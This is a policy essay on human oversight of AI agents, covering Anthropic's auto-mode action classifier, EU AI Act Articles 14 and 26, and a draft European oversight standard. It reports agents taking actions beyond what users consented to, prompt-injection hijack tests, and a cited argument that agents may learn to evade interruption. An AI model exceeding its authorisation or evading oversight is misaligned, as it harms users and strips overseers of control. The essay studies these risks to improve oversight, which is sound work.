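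Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. For a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day, that would be about one unnecessary block instead of 200 prompts.

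Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and an AI model graded the harm. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with no extra safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

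Automated checks therefore seem clearly better than the way people usually answer prompts, but not necessarily better than a careful expert. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. People are probably most useful when they review a few high-stakes actions, with enough time and specific evidence, such as a failed test.

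Neither method is well suited to catching the wrong date in the Lisbon booking. A classifier built like Claude Code's would receive the traveller's request for a flight and the agent's attempt to buy one, but not the conference website, because Anthropic hides the content the agent reads so that malicious text can't influence the classifier. The traveller would see a plausible €412 fare. A separate program that compared the ticket with the conference dates could catch the mistake.

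## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The guidance for agents and the Model Context Protocol, by contrast, leave developers free to give people no working way to supervise an agent. Providers that don't comply with Article 14 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the duty doesn't start until December 2027, and most agents will probably never fall under it.

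### What the provider has to build

Article 14 has five paragraphs, and the first sets out the basic duty. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use, and its design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the interface is part of the legal requirement.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

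Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider could program an agent to wait for approval or state in the instructions that someone must review every decision.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

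- **14(4)(a):** Properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, faults and unexpected performance.
- **14(4)(b):** Stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a decision that a person will take.
- **14(4)(c):** Interpret the system's output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
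- **14(4)(d):** Decide in any situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- **14(4)(e):** Intervene while the system is running, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

None of the five provisions requires the system to wait for approval, so a provider could satisfy (d) and (e) with what Baum and Laux call a switch, without building a gate. The words "in a safe state" in (e) settle one disagreement in the companies' advice, because they are closer to OpenAI's graceful shutdown than to Linear's immediate one.

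The legislators chose to require human approval before action for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

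### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, so if the provider prescribes a review there, the deployer is legally required to carry it out.

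Deployers must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and education, must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

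This division of labour is poorly suited to addressing automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect how carefully people check. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. An employer that gives one recruiter several hundred decisions an hour can prevent careful checking even if the interface is very good. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "training" and "support" in Article 26 should include help with automation bias. This reading is sensible, but no court has yet had reason to adopt it.

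They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to notify, and do no more than add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. It is hard to see how a warning that changes nobody's behaviour contributes to effective oversight.

### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the Annex III areas from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in those areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The reasons given were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of either article.

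Systems already on the market before the relevant date will also be exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly after it, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new private customers for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it does not change the design significantly.

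This gives providers an incentive to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would improve oversight. Few agents stay the same for long, but it is less clear which changes would end the exemption. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in separating expected adaptation from a "substantial modification" when an agent's behaviour shifts in use.

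The European Union also limited how Article 14 applies to products. Machinery moves to its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own safety law already gives equal protection.

### Fines and inspectors

The fines listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* apply directly to deployers who breach Article 26. They apply to Article 14 indirectly, through the provider's general duty under Article 16 to make sure that its system meets the requirements. In both cases the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.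 The 2026 regulation extended this rule to slightly larger "small mid-caps", so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems before selling them, because only biometric systems in that annex can require an outside assessor. After the sale, who supervises the system depends on who made the underlying model. The Commission's AI Office would supervise a recruitment agent that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise the same agent if an unrelated software company built it on OpenAI's model. In either case, a national authority would supervise the employer using the agent.

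The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order changes. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies its orders. A company under investigation can offer commitments. The AI Office can make these binding and must then publish them. A company's own design promise, such as "the agent will ask before it rejects anyone", could therefore become enforceable by fines.

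| Question | Answer for Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| In what words? | "shall", qualified by "effectively" and "appropriate and proportionate" |
| What test? | None in the Act itself; a European standard is in preparation |
| Who checks? | Usually the provider before sale; national authorities or the AI Office afterwards |
| What happens on failure? | A fine, or an order to correct or withdraw the system |

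An inspector can easily establish that a system has no stop button, but compliance with (b) is harder to test because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier write that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since psychologists normally need many decisions to detect it, and that recreating the conditions in an experiment would probably be too expensive. They expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying both articles, and these could describe a good record.

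### Which agents Article 14 covers

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include agents, so the same rules apply to agents as to other AI. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The term "agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026, in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to assess. The code creates no duties for anyone who makes or uses an agent.

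An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product, or if its intended purpose falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III. Autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, but it gave no separate figure for agents.

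Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent that screens CVs as high-risk. They also classify an accounting agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, and a customer service agent if it feeds into certain credit or insurance decisions. They list no high-risk trigger for ordinary coding or marketing agents. Article 14 would therefore not apply to typical uses of Claude Code, although some of the best evidence that human approval fails comes from that product. The Lisbon travel agent is also outside Article 14's scope, because Annex III does not mention booking flights.

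Some rules still apply to agents outside the high-risk class, though none of them requires a stop button. Since August 2026, agents intended to interact with people have had to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation also apply. Organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but the 2026 regulation clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

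Article 14 is harder to apply to general-purpose agents because their risk class depends on their intended purpose. If an employer buys an ordinary office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer has changed that purpose. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 14. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. That exclusion can leave the employer responsible for the design of an agent it can't redesign.

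Under Article 6(3), a provider can also avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a decision that a person makes. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead the person to follow the system, which then in effect makes the decision. Since Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, its protection against automation bias is missing where a provider has underestimated that bias. The provider must document its assessment and authorities can ask for it, but nobody has to approve it in advance.

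### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for an accounting job. Its agent reads the CVs, ranks the applicants, invites 40 to interviews and emails rejections to the other 360. The agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. The provider can't use the exemption in Article 6(3), which doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Article 14 does not prescribe an interface, but a careful provider might build something like this:

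| Requirement | Possible feature |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | A notice that the agent is unreliable on foreign qualifications, and an alert when its rejection rate jumps |
| (b) Automation bias | The recruiter assesses a sample of applicants before seeing the agent's ranking |
| (c) Interpret | Each proposed rejection shows the job requirement that the applicant supposedly missed and the relevant part of the CV |
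| (d) Override or reverse | The recruiter can restore one applicant or discard the whole ranking |
| (e) Stop | A button cancels all unsent emails and lists those already sent |

The employer then has to assign a recruiter who knows the job and has the time to review the cases and the authority to overrule the agent. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system.

Even with these measures, Article 14 would not clearly require the recruiter to approve each rejection, so the agent might send the emails unless the recruiter intervened. A rejected applicant can be reinstated, but only if the employer notices the mistake before filling the job. Holding every email for 24 hours would be an easy way to give the recruiter time to reverse a rejection before it is sent.

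Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a stronger reason to involve the recruiter. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Having the recruiter sign off may not be enough to avoid this restriction. In the SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score had decisively shaped the lender's final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from this that an employer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

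The log might show whether the recruiter reviewed the agent's rejections or simply approved them. If the recruiter approved 360 rejections in 12 minutes, that is two seconds each, and an expert would probably conclude that the recruiter had barely reviewed them. If the recruiter spent two minutes on each, the job would have taken 12 hours, and the employer might reasonably question whether the agent was worth buying.

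Fairness is harder to check. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that promises to select minority groups at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer has to judge whether this is discrimination or chance. They can't decide from the 80% figure alone, because they have to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed ratio.

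The overseer can also make outcomes worse. Automation bias is the only bias that Article 14 names, yet the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment mostly made the opposite error of ignoring useful advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may respond to Article 14(4)(b) by encouraging people to overrule the system too often. Such encouragement would not help an applicant whom the agent ranked fairly but a prejudiced recruiter then rejected.

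### Where Article 14 came from

Article 14 has its origins in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, voluntary guidance published in April 2019 by a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission. The first of its seven requirements was human agency and oversight. Organisations could use an optional trial checklist to check whether they had a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether they had taken safeguards against overreliance.

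Two years later, the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its explanatory memorandum describes the minimum requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" of this group, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. This official citation is strong evidence of the requirements' origin. The final Act also refers to the guidelines in its introductory recitals.

The expert group included employees of Google and IBM, academics, and representatives of consumers and workers. Companies therefore had some influence on the guidelines, but the memorandum doesn't show who contributed the passages on oversight. Microsoft's eighteen guidelines are an unlikely source because the group had already included human oversight in a draft published in December 2018, before Microsoft's came out.

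The April 2021 proposal already had the five-part list in nearly its present form. During the negotiations, legislators softened the duty to let overseers "fully understand" the system, so that overseers now need only "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. Legislators also strengthened the stop control by adding the safe state, added the exemptions from the two-person rule for biometric identification, and renamed the "user" the "deployer". *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a Council of the EU working paper with Austria's comments on the proposal, shows the earlier term.

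Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament explained the concern about automation bias. Parliament cited experiments, warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and noted that a human in the loop is not a feasible remedy in every case. The recitals of the final Act omit this explanation, so a provider reading only the Act would learn that overseers must be aware of automation bias, but not that there was evidence about what causes it.

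### Article 14 beside Microsoft's guidelines

The overlap between Article 14(4) and Microsoft's eighteen guidelines is real but loose.

| Article 14(4) | Nearest guideline | What the guideline lacks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | 1 and 2, on what the system can do and how well | Monitoring for faults |
| (b) Automation bias | None | Everything |
| (c) Interpret output | 11, on why the system did what it did | A requirement that people interpret it correctly |
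| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | 8 on dismissal and 9 on correction | A decision not to use the system at all |
| (e) Intervene or stop | 8, loosely, and 17 on global controls | Stopping an action safely once it has begun |

Only (b) has no counterpart. Guideline 2 could still help a little, because people who know how often a system makes mistakes have more reason to check it.

Conversely, some guidelines have no equivalent in Article 14(4). One is Guideline 10, under which a system that is unsure of the user's goal should ask or do less. The article gives overseers the power to step in but does not require the system to recognise when it needs help. This is a serious omission for agents, because the agent may be the only one able to notice that an instruction was ambiguous.

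The parts that do match, like the stop button, are mostly too common to suggest borrowing.

### Did Microsoft follow the draft law?

The wording on automation bias is a different matter. Both the proposal of April 2021 and Goal A5.2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 want people to "remain aware" of something, which they describe as follows:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Proposed AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced by" the system |
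| Microsoft, Goal A5.2 | "possible tendency of over-relying on outputs produced by the system" |

Both then give the term "automation bias" in brackets. The two groups of drafters could have separately taken that term from psychology, but they are unlikely to have independently invented a phrase as awkward as "possible tendency of over-relying".

Goal A5.2 also uses similar wording to Article 14. It says overseers should know when to "override, intervene, or interrupt", three of the verbs in Article 14(4)(d) and (e), in the same order. Microsoft repeats the sentence on automation bias under Goal T1, which covers systems that inform decisions by or about people. Article 14(4)(b) of the proposal singled out much the same systems.

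Microsoft had plenty of time to read the draft. Lawyers were discussing this clause by February 2022, when *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* appeared. In its introduction to the Standard, Microsoft wrote that it had benefited from a global discussion of responsible AI and that the document would evolve with new laws.

The evidence on the other side is weaker. In the introduction, Microsoft doesn't mention the EU proposal and says it needed its own rules because laws had "not caught up". It also calls the Standard the product of several years' work, so an earlier internal version might have contained the phrase before April 2021. A company might also have suggested the phrase to the Commission, which held a public consultation on AI in 2020. A consultation response containing it would suggest that the Commission took the phrase from industry, rather than the reverse.

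Microsoft probably took the wording from the draft law. If so, legislators influenced a company's internal rule before the law took effect, which is the opposite of company guidelines becoming law.

Microsoft also went further than Article 14, which it seems to have followed. Goal T1 requires teams to document how the system's design "discourages automation bias", whereas Article 14 explicitly requires only that people can stay aware of it. For the recruitment agent, Microsoft's requirement would be harder to satisfy with a warning in the manual.

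### Oversight as cover for bad systems

The best-known objection to laws like Article 14 comes from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overruling it only when it is wrong. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work gives false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

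In the recruitment case, the employer could answer complaints by saying that a trained person was able to review every rejection, and the provider could point to the override button. That would leave the blame with the recruiter, who had two seconds for each applicant. If no recruiter had been involved, somebody might have asked whether the agent was good enough to use.

Later experiments on approval prompts mostly support Green's first claim, at least for people who check many decisions quickly. The second claim is harder to test because it depends on what organisations would have done without an oversight rule. Some might have abandoned the system, but others would have used it with no human check.

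Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. A high-risk system must also meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, and paragraph 2 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain despite these requirements. A provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate recruitment agent on the grounds that a recruiter will catch its mistakes. This is a good answer in principle, but in most Annex III areas the provider itself decides whether it has met the requirements.

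Laux and Ruschemeier offer another reply, based on how they read "effectively". On their reading, a provider breaches Article 14 if overseers approve everything in practice, even if a human is present. The law would then require much of what Green wants, but this depends on authorities being willing to test oversight instead of checking that a button exists.

Green proposes that public agencies bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review and reject the case. The Act requires only a small part of this. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and describe how they will carry out oversight. They don't have to show that the oversight works, and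 an ordinary private employer using an AI recruitment agent doesn't even have to describe it.

Green's remedy is the better rule for public agencies, where a bad system can affect people who have no alternative. For a small employer, running an experiment would often cost more than the agent. Asking the provider for the evidence would make more sense, since one good test could serve all of its customers.

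### Actions that are hard to read or reverse

In 2026, legal scholars Gardhouse and colleagues argued that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to AI agents, which are built to work largely on their own. They say the Act assumes an AI system with clear boundaries and stable risks, and human actors with well-defined roles.

Parts of Article 14 are harder to apply to agents than to a system that produces a score, which a person can read, question and set aside before anything happens. Item (c) depends on a person being able to look at the output and understand what it means, item (d) refers to reversing the output, and item (e) refers to stopping in a safe state. An agent's output is a series of actions, and some of them may be permanent by the time anyone reads the record.

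Gardhouse and colleagues begin with a case where legibility failed. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it lost money overall, selling metal cubes below cost and giving generous discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums are small, and a vending machine is not high-risk. But no single erroneous output explained the loss, so an overseer reviewing each discount separately could have found every one reasonable.

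Nannini and colleagues add that training may give agents a reason to evade oversight. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for successful results, so the agent might learn that it succeeds more often when nobody interrupts it. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

That conclusion can also answer the objection. If people can't oversee an agent effectively, Article 14 forbids the provider from selling it for a high-risk use. That may be the right result, in which case the fault lies with the agent and not the law. The Act is also more flexible than the objection suggests. It requires measures that match the level of autonomy, and point (d) lists disregarding and overriding an output as alternatives to reversing it.

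However, the argument still has force where an agent would be useful and its individual actions can't be undone. A ban would give up the agent's benefits, while a formal stop button would give little protection. Anticipatory oversight, which means setting limits in advance, is meant to avoid both problems. Baum and Laux thought it might suit fast-acting agents. The employer using the recruitment agent might let it invite applicants freely, forbid it to reject anyone with the required qualification, and cap its rejections at 50 a day. Software can enforce such limits while the recruiter is asleep, and Article 14(3) allows the provider to build them in.

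Anticipatory oversight has two weaknesses. First, the people who set the limits have to foresee what could go wrong, and the cap of 50 does not protect the 30 applicants whom the agent rejects unfairly within it. Second, paragraph 1 requires effective oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and point (e) requires that someone can intervene in the running system. Limits set in advance can reduce how much the recruiter has to watch, but under the present wording the provider must still enable the recruiter to intervene.

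## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how to test this. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard to address this. Their draft, prEN 18229-3, goes further than the Act's explicit wording by including a clause on testing for automation bias. But the draft has no legal effect yet, and the finished standard will be voluntary.

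### How a standard gains legal effect

The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. A standard written for the AI Act normally goes through five steps:

1. The European Commission requests it. The current request, from 2025, covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.
2. A committee drafts it. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
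3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote on the draft.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that following the standard before that step "does not produce legal effects".

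If the provider of the recruitment agent follows a cited standard, it is presumed to comply with the Act, and the authorities have to prove otherwise. A provider that ignores the standard can still comply, but it has to prove this another way, for example with its own experiment on whether recruiters notice wrongly rejected applicants. Authorities can rebut the presumption, so following the standard would not fully protect a provider whose overseers approve everything in practice.

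Under the Commission's checklist for assessing standards, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A standard should also not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably, so the drafters can't just copy the word "effectively" from Article 14. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

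### A standard that failed its first vote

The first AI standard to complete the process covers quality management, the internal procedures that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft fell short of the required support, both in the number of national bodies in favour and in their votes weighted by population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in March for disputes over how to resolve them.

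By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, showed the standard as published. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The national bodies can therefore reject a draft without stopping it for long.

That standard took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal around July 2027, five months before Article 14 begins to apply to recruitment agents. This would leave little time to redesign an interface and test it on people.

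In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that key AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, which could speed up the process. CEN and CENELEC (2025) describe the measure as exceptional and temporary, and say the committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they skip the formal vote for the oversight draft, someone who spots a weakness in its test for automation bias could not get it fixed before the standard gains legal effect.

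### What the draft covers

Oversight did not originally have its own standard. National experts received a working draft of a general "trustworthiness framework" in November 2024 (StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024)). By the end of 2025, one part of that framework combined logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee then divided the framework further. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute registered Part 3 as covering transparency and oversight (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026)), and by July transparency had moved to Part 2.

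BSI issued the oversight draft on 30 July 2026, according to its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN followed on 7 August. The German enquiry closed on 7 October. In mid-November, DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still listed only the draft and gave no result for the vote.

DIN sells the draft (about 29 pages) from €105.20, but the contents list is free. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show which problems the draft covers, though not how strict its requirements are. The table pairs some of these headings with illustrative questions they would raise for the recruitment agent. The questions do not come from the draft.

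| Heading | Question for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long does the recruiter have to stop a rejection email? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What protects applicants if the agent acts too fast for anyone to step in? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when 360 rejections arrive at once? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much risk can the provider leave for the employer to manage? |
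| Testing for automation bias | Do recruiters notice when the ranking is wrong? |
| Disregard; Override; Reverse | Can the recruiter ignore a ranking, change it, or reinstate an applicant? |
| Safe state transition | If the recruiter stops the agent halfway through a batch, what happens to the remaining emails? |

The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A recruiter overseeing a hiring agent might check last week's rejections, respond to an alert when the rejection rate jumps, or watch the agent as it works. Judging by their names, all three are switches in Baum and Laux's terms. Only the heading on remote biometric identification suggests a gate. There, the draft covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Article 14 makes the same distinction.

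Relying on switches is reasonable for a system that makes hundreds of decisions, because people respond poorly to approval prompts. But a retrospective review in January can't help an applicant who lost a job to someone else in December. The clause on reaction time could solve this problem if it makes providers choose a measure that takes effect before the harm becomes permanent.

The clause on technical infeasibility can't waive Article 14's requirement that people be able to intervene in a running system, although the article's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the drafters some leeway. The clause would be most useful if it required limits set in advance wherever a person would be too slow to intervene.

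### Testing for automation bias

The clause on testing for automation bias could matter more than the rest of the draft, because a test could show whether a warning in the manual changes what people do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the CEN and CENELEC framework among the standards meant to guide compliance testing for human oversight.

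The draft's two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing, together take up less than a page, while biometric identification gets about two pages. A short clause could still be strict, since one sentence is enough to set a minimum catch rate.

To meet the Commission's checklist, though, the test has to be reproducible, so the standard would need to specify how many errors to plant, how many people to test, how fast they must work and what counts as a pass. For example, if the provider plants only 20 wrongful rejections among the agent's decisions and recruiters catch 17, or 85%, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, even if the 20 results are independent. If the standard leaves these choices to the provider, a weak system could pass an easy test, as it could under Microsoft's Goal A5.

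Under the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but how carefully a recruiter checks the agent's rejections depends partly on the workload the employer sets. The provider could address this by testing the agent at a particular workload and stating the maximum in the instructions for use, which the draft also covers. Article 26 would then bind the employer to a limit of, say, 30 rejections an hour.

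The same criterion may be a problem for the clause "Manual reviewer competency requirements" in the part on biometric identification. The drafters could probably avoid this by having the provider specify the necessary skills.

### Where the wording comes from

The Act is the clearest source of the draft's wording. The draft uses "disregard", "override" and "reverse" as three consecutive headings, in the same order as in Article 14(4)(d), and "safe state" comes from the next point. An annex maps the standard to the Act's requirements.

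No comparable evidence shows that the draft drew on company design guidelines. The draft's contents list includes a bibliography but not the works cited in it. The public project pages and the unions' newsletter do not mention Microsoft's guidelines or the ISO 9241 series, the main international standards on usability. The drafters might still have used either, but the documents that would show who proposed each clause are confidential. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work.

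ISO and IEC are preparing separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) dates the start of the project to August 2023. The draft was out for ballot until February 2026, and Luxembourg's July list still showed it as under development. The document is only "guidance", according to its title, and it would create no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited a European version.

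ISO and IEC are also working on human-machine teaming, including a collection of use cases and a proposed standard on how organisations should put it into practice. These may suit agents well because they cover shared work, but they are further from having legal force.

International standards don't automatically satisfy the Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for which Microsoft holds certification, and found it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because its concept of "risk" differs fundamentally from the Act's.

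### Who writes the standard

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replies that more than half of the experts in a 2025 survey of JTC 21 came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

These claims are hard to compare, and there are no official figures on how many members work for companies or consultancies. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and the unions' newsletter cautions that the responses may not be representative. If the "independent" category includes self-employed consultants, some of them may have technology companies as clients, and the committee doesn't publish who those clients are. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting and a small charity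 may not be able to.

Trade unions and consumer groups take part in the process. ETUC leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, with the European consumer organisation ANEC as co-chair, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds both organisations' work on standards in all fields, giving ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million.

But neither has a vote, because only the national bodies do. Slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) published from a January event describe ETUC's formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The unions could try to influence the vote through the national bodies, but they don't have 34 experts to send. This seriously limits their influence on a standard that may decide how many rejections a recruiter has to check in an hour.

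Efforts to speed up the work may narrow participation further. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC's technical board asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active. This is an efficient way to finish a late text, but it favours those who could afford to take part from the start.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

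The Commission defended the existing arrangements. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission argued that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests, and that drafts are not yet part of EU law. It also rejected adopting the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

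The last argument is a good reason to include companies, because a standard for agents would probably be worse if no one who builds agents helped write it. But it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing which experts work for those companies.

The argument about drafts is weaker. EU case law gives the public a right to see harmonised standards once they have legal effect, but by then it is too late to influence the text. The Commission also points out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The enquiry would be a much weaker safeguard if CEN and CENELEC skipped the formal vote and left the comments for the next version.

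The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how to do so. The decision leaves the confidentiality rules in place, so the public still can't check how much companies contributed to the oversight draft.

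### Spain's free guide

Until the European standard is ready, providers can use a free guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI. The guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and came from a pilot project with companies. AESIA describes it as "not legally binding" and plans to update it as the European standards develop.

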